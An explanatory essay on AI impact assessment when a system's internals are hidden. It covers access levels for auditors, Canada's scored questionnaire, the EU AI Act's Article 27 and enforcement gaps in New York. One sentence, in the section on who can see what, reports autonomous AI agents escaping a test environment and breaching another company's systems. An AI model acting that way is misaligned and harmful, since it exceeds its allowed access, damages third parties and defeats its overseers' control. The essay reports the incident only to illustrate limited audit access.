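# Assessing the Impact of Deployed AI Systems Without Knowing Their Internal Workings

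## What is assessed when the internals are unknown

An impact assessment of an AI system is a structured, documented judgement of what the system does, or is likely to do, to people and institutions. Government departments, companies, regulators, journalists and academics make these assessments. Many do so without knowing the system's internals: its code, its training data, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to calculate its outputs), and the computation that turns an input into an output. They rely on documents, the system's responses to test inputs, and records of what happened to people.

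Suppose a city office that pays emergency rent grants gets more applications than its staff can check. It buys a tool that gives each application a fraud score between 0 and 100. Applications that score above 80 go to an officer, who decides whether to pay. The vendor provides a brochure with an accuracy figure but does not share the code. Six months later, a councillor asks the office whether the tool is hurting honest applicants.

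### Output, outcome and impact

The tool's output is the score. Other systems produce a ranking, a recommendation or a piece of text. The outcome is what later happens to the applicant, such as whether she receives the grant or is evicted before it arrives, even if the tool had no effect on it. Impact is the difference between what happens when the tool is used and what would have happened without it. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) gave almost the same definition in a 2009 primer on assessing projects and policies of every kind.

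The tool's impact on an applicant is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is her outcome if the office uses the tool and Y₀ is her outcome if it doesn't. Nobody observes both, so assessors have to estimate the difference by comparing groups of applicants. The word "impact" is not always used this way. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), which the UK government wrote for public services, mostly reserves "impacts" for the long-term results that follow outputs and outcomes.

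A tool can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose the vendor truthfully reports 95 percent accuracy, meaning that the tool correctly sorts 95 percent of fraudulent applications and 95 percent of honest ones. If 300 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, the tool flags 285 of them, but it also flags 485 of the 9,700 honest ones. Nearly two in three flagged applications are therefore honest. This happens because the base rate, the share of all applications that are fraudulent, is only 3 percent.

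Whether those 485 people come to any harm depends on how quickly the officers respond. Someone who gets a call the same afternoon loses an hour, but if the backlog takes six weeks to clear, some of them lose the flat, even though the score is equally accurate in both cases. The tool could still do better than the process it replaced, since officers may have delayed a thousand honest applicants on a hunch.

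In practice, too, a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to its benefit. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) contrast two education programmes. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested that it had weak or no effects on students. The programmes and study designs differ, so the contrast is loose, but either result would be hard to guess from the underlying model's accuracy.

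The UK guidance includes an invented case, similar to the rent office, that shows how easily the step from outcome to impact can go wrong. A department randomly gives some grant officers a fraud-flagging tool and leaves the others without it. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the tool reject 10 percent and the others reject 5 percent, so using the tool leads to about 1,000 extra rejections. The department can't directly observe whether those rejections were correct, so it looks at appeals. The two groups have the same share of rejections appealed and the same share overturned. The guidance concludes that the extra rejections did not come at the expense of legitimate applicants.

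That conclusion looks too strong, because the group with the tool had twice as many rejections. If 4 in every 100 rejections are overturned on appeal in both groups, 40 applicants were wrongly rejected without the tool and 80 with it. These figures exclude anyone who was entitled to the money but never appealed.

### Who is involved, and what each can see

In the rent case, the vendor is the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. It has access to the tool's internals and its own test results, but probably knows little about who in this city got a grant. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It has the applications, the scores, the officers' decisions and the appeals, but cannot inspect the tool's internals.

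The applicant sees a letter, but European data protection law entitles her to somewhat more. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the customer must be able to understand which of his data went into the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not an intelligible explanation. If the credit assessment firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

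So a regulator can sometimes examine what the applicant can't. However, *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources, and typically choose other forms of investigation. External auditors see only what they are given access to, mostly on terms set by the organisation they are examining. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent case. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

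### Four levels of access

| Access | What an assessor would hold in the rent case | What that could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | The contract, the brochure, council minutes | What the tool is for, and which data the vendor says it uses |
| Outputs | Scores for real or invented applications | Whether two applications that differ only in surname get different scores |
| The deployer's records | Applications, scores, decisions, payment dates, appeals | Whom the officers refused, and how long flagged applicants waited |
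| Internals | Code, weights, training data | Which details move the score, and what past cases the model learned from |

Auditors can sometimes find flaws in a system using public information. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes how a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta from its published methodology, and found contaminated training data. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links government records about the same person, but could not get access. It published its method and its human rights findings instead.

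Researchers can measure a system's errors directly from its outputs alone. The standard example is the *Gender Shades* study, recounted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three commercial face-analysis services and checked the gender each service returned against the label. The services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The rent office would learn a good deal about the scores from the same technique, but nothing about the six-week pile.

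To assess a system's decisions as a whole, an auditor needs records of them, which can vary in detail. A deployer might release only totals for each group, or a row for each person, with or without the model's output. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that trimming or anonymising the individual rows to protect privacy could badly distort the measured gap between groups, so an auditor given such data may still reach the wrong answer.

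Internals also include several kinds of material, especially for the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists weights, successive saved versions of a model, training documentation and logs of computing use as separate items an auditor might ask for. Computer scientists distinguish black-box access (inputs and outputs only), white-box access (everything inside the model), grey-box access (something in between) and "outside-the-box" access (documents and other context). These four levels are not cumulative, so a team could have all of the rent tool's code without knowing whom the officers refused.

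### Before use, under audit, after deployment

The names for the different kinds of assessment are somewhat inconsistent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that two terms, "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment", were used for four distinct practices. The most useful way to distinguish assessments is probably by when they are done.

An assessment before use is a forecast. The organisation building or buying the system usually makes the forecast, and can draw on details that outsiders lack. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) adopts an IAIA definition in which the point of assessing early is that there is "still an opportunity to modify" or abandon the plan. The rent office had this opportunity before it signed the contract.

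An audit is an examination of a specific system against stated criteria by someone outside the team that runs it. Auditors call it first-party when the organisation's own staff do the work, second-party when a contractor does, and third-party when the auditor is independent. Audits vary widely in scope. A bias audit, as the Ada Lovelace Institute uses the term, tests one narrow hypothesis, such as whether scores differ by gender, so a clean result does not rule out other kinds of discrimination. A regulatory inspection checks a whole system against legal rules, and generally needs either the deployer's cooperation or a regulator with the power to compel it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who are professional auditors, do not count journalism, advocacy or policy mapping as audits, however valuable they are.

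Evaluators study a system after deployment to find out what changed. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK government's manual on evaluation, includes the question "By how much?" The councillor's question is of this kind. Stanford researchers addressed a similar question in a 2018 study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff taking calls about possible child neglect or abuse had begun to see a computed risk score for each child. The researchers compared the periods before and after the tool was introduced. Decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate, and decisions not to investigate became slightly less accurate. The researchers left the effect on children's safety and wellbeing, the purpose of the service, to further work.

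### Where the idea came from

Impact assessment predates the AI systems it is now applied to. From 1 January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required United States federal agencies to set out the environmental consequences of a proposed action. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) calls it the first of many such laws. The European Community followed with a directive in 1985, and most countries now have some equivalent. Social, human rights and privacy assessments developed alongside environmental assessment.

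The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, applied the model to government algorithms in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). The report proposed that each public agency tell the public about a system before acquiring it, assess the likely effects itself, take comments, give outside researchers continuing access, and let people challenge an inadequate assessment. European law already required similar data protection assessments, but organisations did not have to publish them or let outside researchers review them.

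Reisman and colleagues emphasized notice because of what had happened in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform free of charge, which kept it out of the city council's view. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues credited the environmental precedent with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but said it had not solved environmental degradation. Others still took up the idea quickly. By late summer 2021, Stahl and colleagues could find 38 published methods for assessing the impact of AI, some of which now have legal force.

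### Why assessors do without the internals

Assessors often have to work without seeing a system's internals because firms resist opening their models. Goyal and colleagues report that firms do so because access can expose trade secrets and personal data. This fear has some basis, since outsiders have extracted training data from models using only ordinary queries, but it does not justify keeping everything secret. Reisman and colleagues doubted that a trade secret could cover the existence of a system, its purpose or an agency's own assessment of it. They advised agencies to require vendors to waive secrecy over test results before signing a contract.

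Buying from a vendor creates a further difficulty. Liu and colleagues point out that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own models, and that the vendor has usually developed its product on a different population, so its performance figures may not carry over. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a serious example. When outside researchers checked it, it missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

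With general-purpose models such as chatbots, even the provider's understanding is limited. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes the behaviour of these models as often difficult to predict "even for developers", in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The rent office's tool may well be a simple formula, in which case only the other two obstacles remain.

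If the vendor disclosed everything about the tool's internals, the office could learn, for instance, whether the score depends on postcode or whether the model learned from unfair past decisions. Access to the internals also helps an auditor catch a developer who doctors the answers to test queries, and auditors disagree about how much they can learn about other questions from outside access alone. But the internals determine only how an application becomes a score. The officer then makes the decision using that score, and how much the decision harms the applicant depends heavily on her circumstances. The code also doesn't show what the office would have done without the tool.

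Each of these can outweigh the model's own effect. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers randomised which caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions for helping jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, so even a flawless model would have made little difference. In Buenos Aires, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount, the law allowed the city to use a facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Technical examinations ordered by a court in 2022 documented searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, which could have happened however accurately the system matched faces.

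## How assessment frameworks work

An organisation that has to assess a system before using it usually follows a framework, which is a list of questions, often with a way of grading the answers and a set of duties that depend on the grade. Canada's federal government has one of the easiest frameworks to study because it publishes the questions, the scoring rules and the completed forms. European Union law includes a similar duty to assess systems, but it involves no scoring and does not apply until December 2027.

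### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support a decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The rule comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for departments, maintains the questionnaire. The May 2026 edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk.

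Staff fill in the form at the start of the design phase and again just before launch. The department publishes the second version, and has to revisit it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Use: why the department wants to automate, and whom it serves |
| System | 9 | 17 | Origin: who built it, who configured it, who answers for it |
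| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Internals |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Use: what kind of decision it is |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Use: what could happen to clients, and for how long |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Both: training data, and the personal information fed in |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department talked to |
| De-risking measures | 37 | 67 | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy |
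| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. The algorithm questions cover whether the method is a trade secret, whether it follows written rules or patterns learned from data, whether it keeps learning in use, and whether it takes account of protected characteristics such as race. A few of the data questions also concern the system's internals, such as whether the training data represent the people the department serves. Almost all the other questions are about use, such as what officers do with the output, whether a wrong decision can be reversed, and which clients would suffer most.

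The algorithm area carries only 9 percent of the risk points, so a department that bought its system from a vendor could answer most of the form without seeing any code. The directive deals with the rest partly by contract, requiring departments that buy proprietary software to keep the government's right to access and test it in case of an audit, an investigation or a court case.

When a department can't answer a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department that doesn't know whether a safeguard exists gets no credit for it. But for risk questions, the rule can make a system look safer. A department that can't tell whether a vendor's model uses clients' ethnicity, for example, would presumably answer that it doesn't. The 2025 wording softens this a little by allowing "unsure" as an answer on training data, with a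 box for the reason.

### From answers to an impact level

The tool's public code, described in *aia eia js*, assigns a fixed number of points to many answers. Officials at the Secretariat told Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that they set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*).

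Adding up the points on the risk questions gives the raw impact score, R. Adding up the points on the mitigation questions gives the mitigation score, M. The current score then depends on whether M reaches 80 percent of its maximum, which at present means 61.6 out of 77:

- if M is below 61.6, the current score is R;
- if M is 61.6 or more, the current score is 0.85 × R.

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level, from 1 (little to no impact) to 4 (very high impact).

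If the rent office were a federal department and its fraud tool had a raw score of 92, or 54 percent of the maximum, the tool would be at level 3. It would stay there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score would fall to 78.2, or 46 percent, and it would drop to level 2. Documenting one more procedure would therefore lower the level without any change to the tool or the applicants.

An appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the duties for each level. The table gives the main duties from the 2023 version and the score ranges, which are the same today.

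| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | As level 3 |
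| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for any refusal | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Who decides | The system may | The system may | A person must make the final decision | As level 3 |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

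In the rent office's case, then, the sixty-second mitigation point would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary in *Progress on AI in government* mentions more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing. The Secretariat's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required a notice to clients, basic staff training and sign-off by an assistant deputy minister even for level 1 systems, but it exempted those systems from expert review. The final text may differ from the draft, but departments still face stricter expert review and more human involvement as the level rises.

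### The Employment Insurance case

Employment Insurance is Canada's federal benefit for people out of work. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the payment. About 300,000 of these recalculations have come in each year since 2013, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The department trained a model on its own records to predict whether each recalculation in the backlog would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the "no change" cases and send the rest to officers.

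Employment and Social Development Canada's completed form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, shows a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and an impact level of 1. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, so today's maximums of 169 for the raw score and 77 for mitigation don't apply. The right maximums are probably 126 and 46, from a previous edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. If so, the mitigation score is 63 percent of its maximum, which is too low for the deduction, and the current score stays at 30. That is 24 percent of 126, just inside level 1.

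The 30 points came from these areas:

- 18 from the data questions, including 4 for using personal information, 4 for combining several data sources and 4 for connecting to other computer systems;
- 9 from the impact questions, of which 5 are the minimum of one point each for effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment;
- 2 from the project questions, because without the system the department could not deliver the service on time;
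- 1 from the decision question, because the decision concerns social assistance;
- none from the algorithm questions.

Three more points would have put the system at 26 percent and level 2. At the time, nine questions in the project area could add to the score, and they were worth up to 27 points in total, an average of three each. The department scored zero on eight of them. One of those eight was whether the clients are "particularly vulnerable". The department answered no, although the programme pays people who have lost their jobs. Answering yes to that question alone could plausibly have moved the system up a level.

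The form has a box for justifying each severity rating. In the box for the effect on rights, the department wrote that the model aims to reduce the backlog, ease officers' workload and improve service. It pasted the same paragraph under dignity and under how long the effects would last. The paragraph gives reasons for wanting the system, which have no bearing on how badly it could hurt someone.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The department received 4 risk points for connecting the system to other computer systems, then a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. It also answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain. But the algorithm is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and later in the form the department reports that the system cannot produce reasons for its decisions.

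The department's most informative answer is on economic interests, where it chose "little to no impact". It wrote that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits "at a rate of 90%", and that the worst case is a person entitled to a higher benefit whose claim the model marks as unchanged. The 90 percent could mean two things. If 90 percent of the claims the model marks "no change" really are unchanged, then 100 of every 1,000 closed claims are wrong, and some of those people are owed money. If the model finds 90 percent of the truly unchanged claims, the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people it misses.

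As safeguards, staff were to check a random sample of the closed claims by hand and recalculate any claim if the claimant asked about it. The random sample is a good idea, and if the department recorded the results, it could work out how many people lost money. The second safeguard is weaker because someone who doesn't know she is underpaid has no reason to ask, and at level 1 the department did not have to tell her that a model was involved. The department consulted five groups inside government and nobody outside.

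### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to social assistance, before they first use it. The assessment does not assign points or impact levels. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set terms for life and health insurance. It covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, excluding those that run critical infrastructure. A private firm that screens job applicants with AI would have no duty under Article 27, even though the Act treats hiring as high-risk.

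If the rent office were in the EU, the article would probably cover its fraud tool, since the tool helps decide who gets public assistance. The office would have to describe where the score enters its process, how often it will use the tool and for how long. It would also have to name the groups of people the tool is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. Finally, it would have to explain how officers oversee the tool and what the office will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible and how an applicant can complain.

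The office could write all of this without knowing the tool's internals, but it would depend heavily on the vendor when listing the likely harms. For that list, it must take into account the information that the Act obliges providers to give their customers. If the vendor's instructions don't mention that most of the applicants the tool flags are honest, the office may not think of it. Of the two, only the office knows about the six-week backlog.

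Once the office has finished the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one the provider has made. It must update the assessment if any part goes out of date.

The notification is supposed to include a completed questionnaire. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, has to supply the template but had not yet produced it at the start of 2025. The Act sets no deadline for the template, so a deployer preparing its first assessment needs to check whether it has come out since.

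The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the application of Article 27 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason for easing the Act's timetable and burdens is that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Colorado went further and repealed its duty. The regulation also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, an older European requirement for risky uses of personal data. That should save work, since both documents describe the same process and many of the same people. However, an assessment of how an office handles personal data may not cover late payments, so reuse could leave out the harm that matters most to the rent applicants.

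Another change in the regulation may help deployers more. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently requires data on people's ethnicity, which European law restricts. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The regulation extends it to deployers, under strict conditions, and gives eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of where bias can shut people out of services. The rent office could then test the scores for bias itself, without relying on the vendor's figures.

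### HUDERIA and ISO/IEC 42005

Two other frameworks are voluntary. HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI committee adopted the method in November 2024 to accompany the Council's AI treaty. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is guidance from the two main international standards bodies for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

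HUDERIA gives consultation the largest role, making stakeholder engagement one of its four main parts, alongside context analysis, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. The assessor identifies the people the system could affect and checks its own list of harms against what they say. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the organisation identifies the people and groups with an interest in the system, but decides for itself how far to involve them. The EU Act only encourages deployers to involve representatives of affected groups, and does so in its introductory text.

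Canada's form now includes a direct question about whether the department consulted the clients the system will affect most. A department may answer no if it explains why. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points and de-risking measures are worth 67, so going by the published maximums, a department could earn the full 15 percent deduction without consulting anyone.

The frameworks also differ in how they judge severity. HUDERIA separately assesses how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is. For the rent office, an eviction would rate as grave and hard to reverse even if it happened to only a few applicants. Canada's questionnaire covers several of the same factors but adds their points to those for data sources and security classifications. Under ISO/IEC 42005, each organisation sets its own scale, so two companies could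 both follow the guidance and grade the same harm differently.

None of the four frameworks gives an outside body a general power to refuse a system based on the assessment. HUDERIA comes closest, because its first stage includes judging whether AI is suitable for the problem at all. Under the treaty it accompanies, governments also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Under ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation can define uses it will restrict and decide who must approve the rest, but it is then judging its own systems. The EU AI Act bans some practices in a separate article, but a deployer that completes an Article 27 assessment of a lawful system can go ahead whatever the assessment found.

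In Canada, no score automatically leads to a refusal. Ministers could refuse a level 4 system when the department asks for approval, but under the 2023 rules a department needed no special approval to operate a level 1 or 2 system.

### How much a score is worth

Critics of scoring object that the department that wants the system answers the questions, and that officials decide how much each answer counts without an agreed measure of harm.

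The Employment Insurance form supports the first complaint. A department can also see its result before committing to it. According to the start page of the version the Employment Insurance team used, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, answers stay on the user's own computer and departments may use the tool as many times as they like. This helps teams plan early for the safeguards they will need, but it also lets a team just above a threshold reconsider a few answers before anyone else sees them. There is no evidence that the Employment Insurance team did so.

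The main check on the answers is expert review. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a reviewer starts by comparing the answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If the two don't match, the reviewer should stop until the department resolves the discrepancy. A reviewer who followed this guide would probably have noticed the closed system that connects to other systems. But only systems at level 2 or above get a reviewer, so if a department underestimates a system's risk enough to place it at level 1, no reviewer checks the answers.

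The current tool's arithmetic illustrates the second complaint, about the weights. Imagine a system whose effects on rights, health and income are very high and irreversible. If it had the worst possible answers to every question in the project, decision and impact areas, and no points anywhere else, it would score 22 + 8 + 52 = 82 out of 169. That is 49 percent, which is level 2, "moderate impact". This exact case is unlikely because a real system would also get points for its data, but it shows that when scores are added, a low score for data handling can offset a severe harm to people. The data area is also worth slightly more than the impact area, 55 points against 52.

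A scoring rule could avoid this by using the worst single rating to set a minimum level. For example, if any answer on rights, health or income were "very high", the system could not be rated below level 3. The tool's published thresholds include no such rule.

There is also no outside standard for checking the numbers. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that people trying to apply it had looked for the bar they needed to meet, and that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to the record on openparliament.ca. A score of 24 percent is therefore a position on the Secretariat's scale, not an estimate of how many people the system will harm or how badly.

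Defenders of the tool can accept all of this, because they mostly value it for other reasons. The first is that it makes departments write things down and publish them. Outsiders can see all the faults in the Employment Insurance form because the department had to release it. They can also see the 90 percent figure, the type of model and the spot checks, which they could otherwise have obtained only by a formal request, if at all.

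Immigration lawyers have benefited most clearly. By early 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. Kaye found that these were the main public source of information about the tools that sort the lawyers' clients. For one tool, which triages applications to an international youth work programme, the department also published its analysis of effects by gender and age. The lawyer William Tao, who had been critical of the process, called this "unheard of". Without access to any code, Tao and others learned from the publication that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

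The other defence is that a rough score is enough to match safeguards to risk. Departments have limited time, and it would make little sense to send a tool that sorts routine mail to a committee of ministers. Scores do separate systems to some degree. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* put a prototype AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases at level 2, using the same version of the questionnaire that put the Employment Insurance model at level 1. Article 27 has no scale, which avoids false precision but leaves a deployer that identifies a grave harm without a fixed list of extra duties. The deployer must work out for itself what measures are proportionate.

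The Secretariat has also responded to some of the weaknesses. The old form had a box for explaining why the effect on rights was "as per selected option above". The 2025 wording requires the department to describe how it determined the level, which human rights frameworks it considered and which risks it found. A pasted paragraph about the backlog would now clearly fail to answer the question. A new question covers harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the worst case for the Employment Insurance model. In its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Secretariat also proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that the department had complied.

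The quality of an assessment depends as much on who completes it as on how its questions are worded. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps oversee the tool, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments had often completed the early ones alone, and he doubted that technical staff without a background in law or social effects were equipped for the job. He thought the assessments were more robust when departments worked with his team, which they are not required to do.

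The defence seems right about the documents but only half right about the score. A crude score can sort systems by how much scrutiny they need, provided someone catches the serious underestimates. At present, a mistake does the most damage when it puts a system at the lowest level, where there is no reviewer and few of the other safeguards apply. The Secretariat could fix much of this cheaply by having experts review a random sample of level 1 forms each year, much as the Employment Insurance staff planned to do with the claims their model closed.

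## Why many assessments never start

A Canadian department that opens the questionnaire already knows that it has an automated system and that the directive covers it. Many organisations never reach that point. Some don't know which AI systems they use, and others conclude that no rule applies to them. Those that try to assess a system may lack information, staff or a reason to finish.

### Not knowing which systems are in use

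In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that there was "no inventory of what AI the state is using" (quoted in Government Technology). None of the four agencies his auditors examined kept a formal list. The state's central technology office told the auditors that it learned about an AI system when an agency asked to buy one or asked for help, according to the legal blog NYPPL (2025).

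The technology office published its first inventory that December. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported anything, for a total of 19 programs. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that at least seven county social services departments used AI chatbots that were not on the list. The list also omitted the State Police's use of Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, although it appeared in state contract records. The technology office's director told a budget hearing that he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be". California reported no high-risk use of AI in any of its agencies.

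Some of the gaps come from the instructions. New York's inventory left out "back-office or purely internal" tools. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, pointed out that an internal tool may still affect the public if it prioritises grant applications or flags cases for investigation. The rent office's fraud tool does both, but the office's staff could honestly classify it as back-office software because applicants never see it.

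Langevin thought the federal government's inventory was better. Federal agencies have to determine whether a system could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and their answers go through several stages of review. This test seems the right starting point because it is based on the people a system affects rather than on who operates it.

The state comptroller first criticised New York City's "ad hoc" approach to AI governance in 2023, and his follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory, relies on agencies to report their own tools, and treats some risk assessments as voluntary. The city replied that its March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. City law required a new Office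 of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, but by September the city had set aside money for six positions and announced little else.

A private company can end up using AI that nobody there decided to buy. For *Scratching the surface of responsible AI in financial services*, Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025) interviewed 15 professionals at European financial firms. Several complained that their software suppliers introduced AI features already switched on. One interviewee described a Dutch organisation that blocked Microsoft's generative AI tools for this reason, then spent six months assessing the risks before enabling them. A less watchful customer would have started using the tools without an assessment.

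### Deciding that the rule does not apply

An organisation that knows about a system must then decide, usually alone, whether a rule covers it. New York's Department of Motor Vehicles has used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010. It told the Comptroller's auditors that it did not consider the software to be AI, and exempted it from the department's own AI oversight. However, the state's definition of AI explicitly includes systems that make recommendations from images. The Office for the Aging, which gives older people a talking companion device, was unsure whether the state's AI policy applied. The policy did apply, and the device later appeared in the inventory, but the facial recognition software did not.

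New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and gender bias every year, and to publish the results. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, because its recruiters rely more on the score. Only the employer knows how much its recruiters rely on the score.

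*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
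| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

These figures are low, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have used them in ways the law does not cover. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates.

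Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard later wrote that fewer than 5 percent of covered employers had published an audit, but nobody knows how many employers are covered. The best clue is that 23 of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email said the law did not apply to them. One employer used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply.

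The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for catching employers that wrongly exempt themselves. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

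The 17 problems concerned issues such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that researchers and campaigners had already identified all 32 companies as publishing an audit. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the city checked published audits poorly, but it can't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

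The department mostly waited for complaints to find those employers. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline worked, a rejected candidate would need to know that software had scored her, and how much weight the recruiter gave the score, before she could complain.

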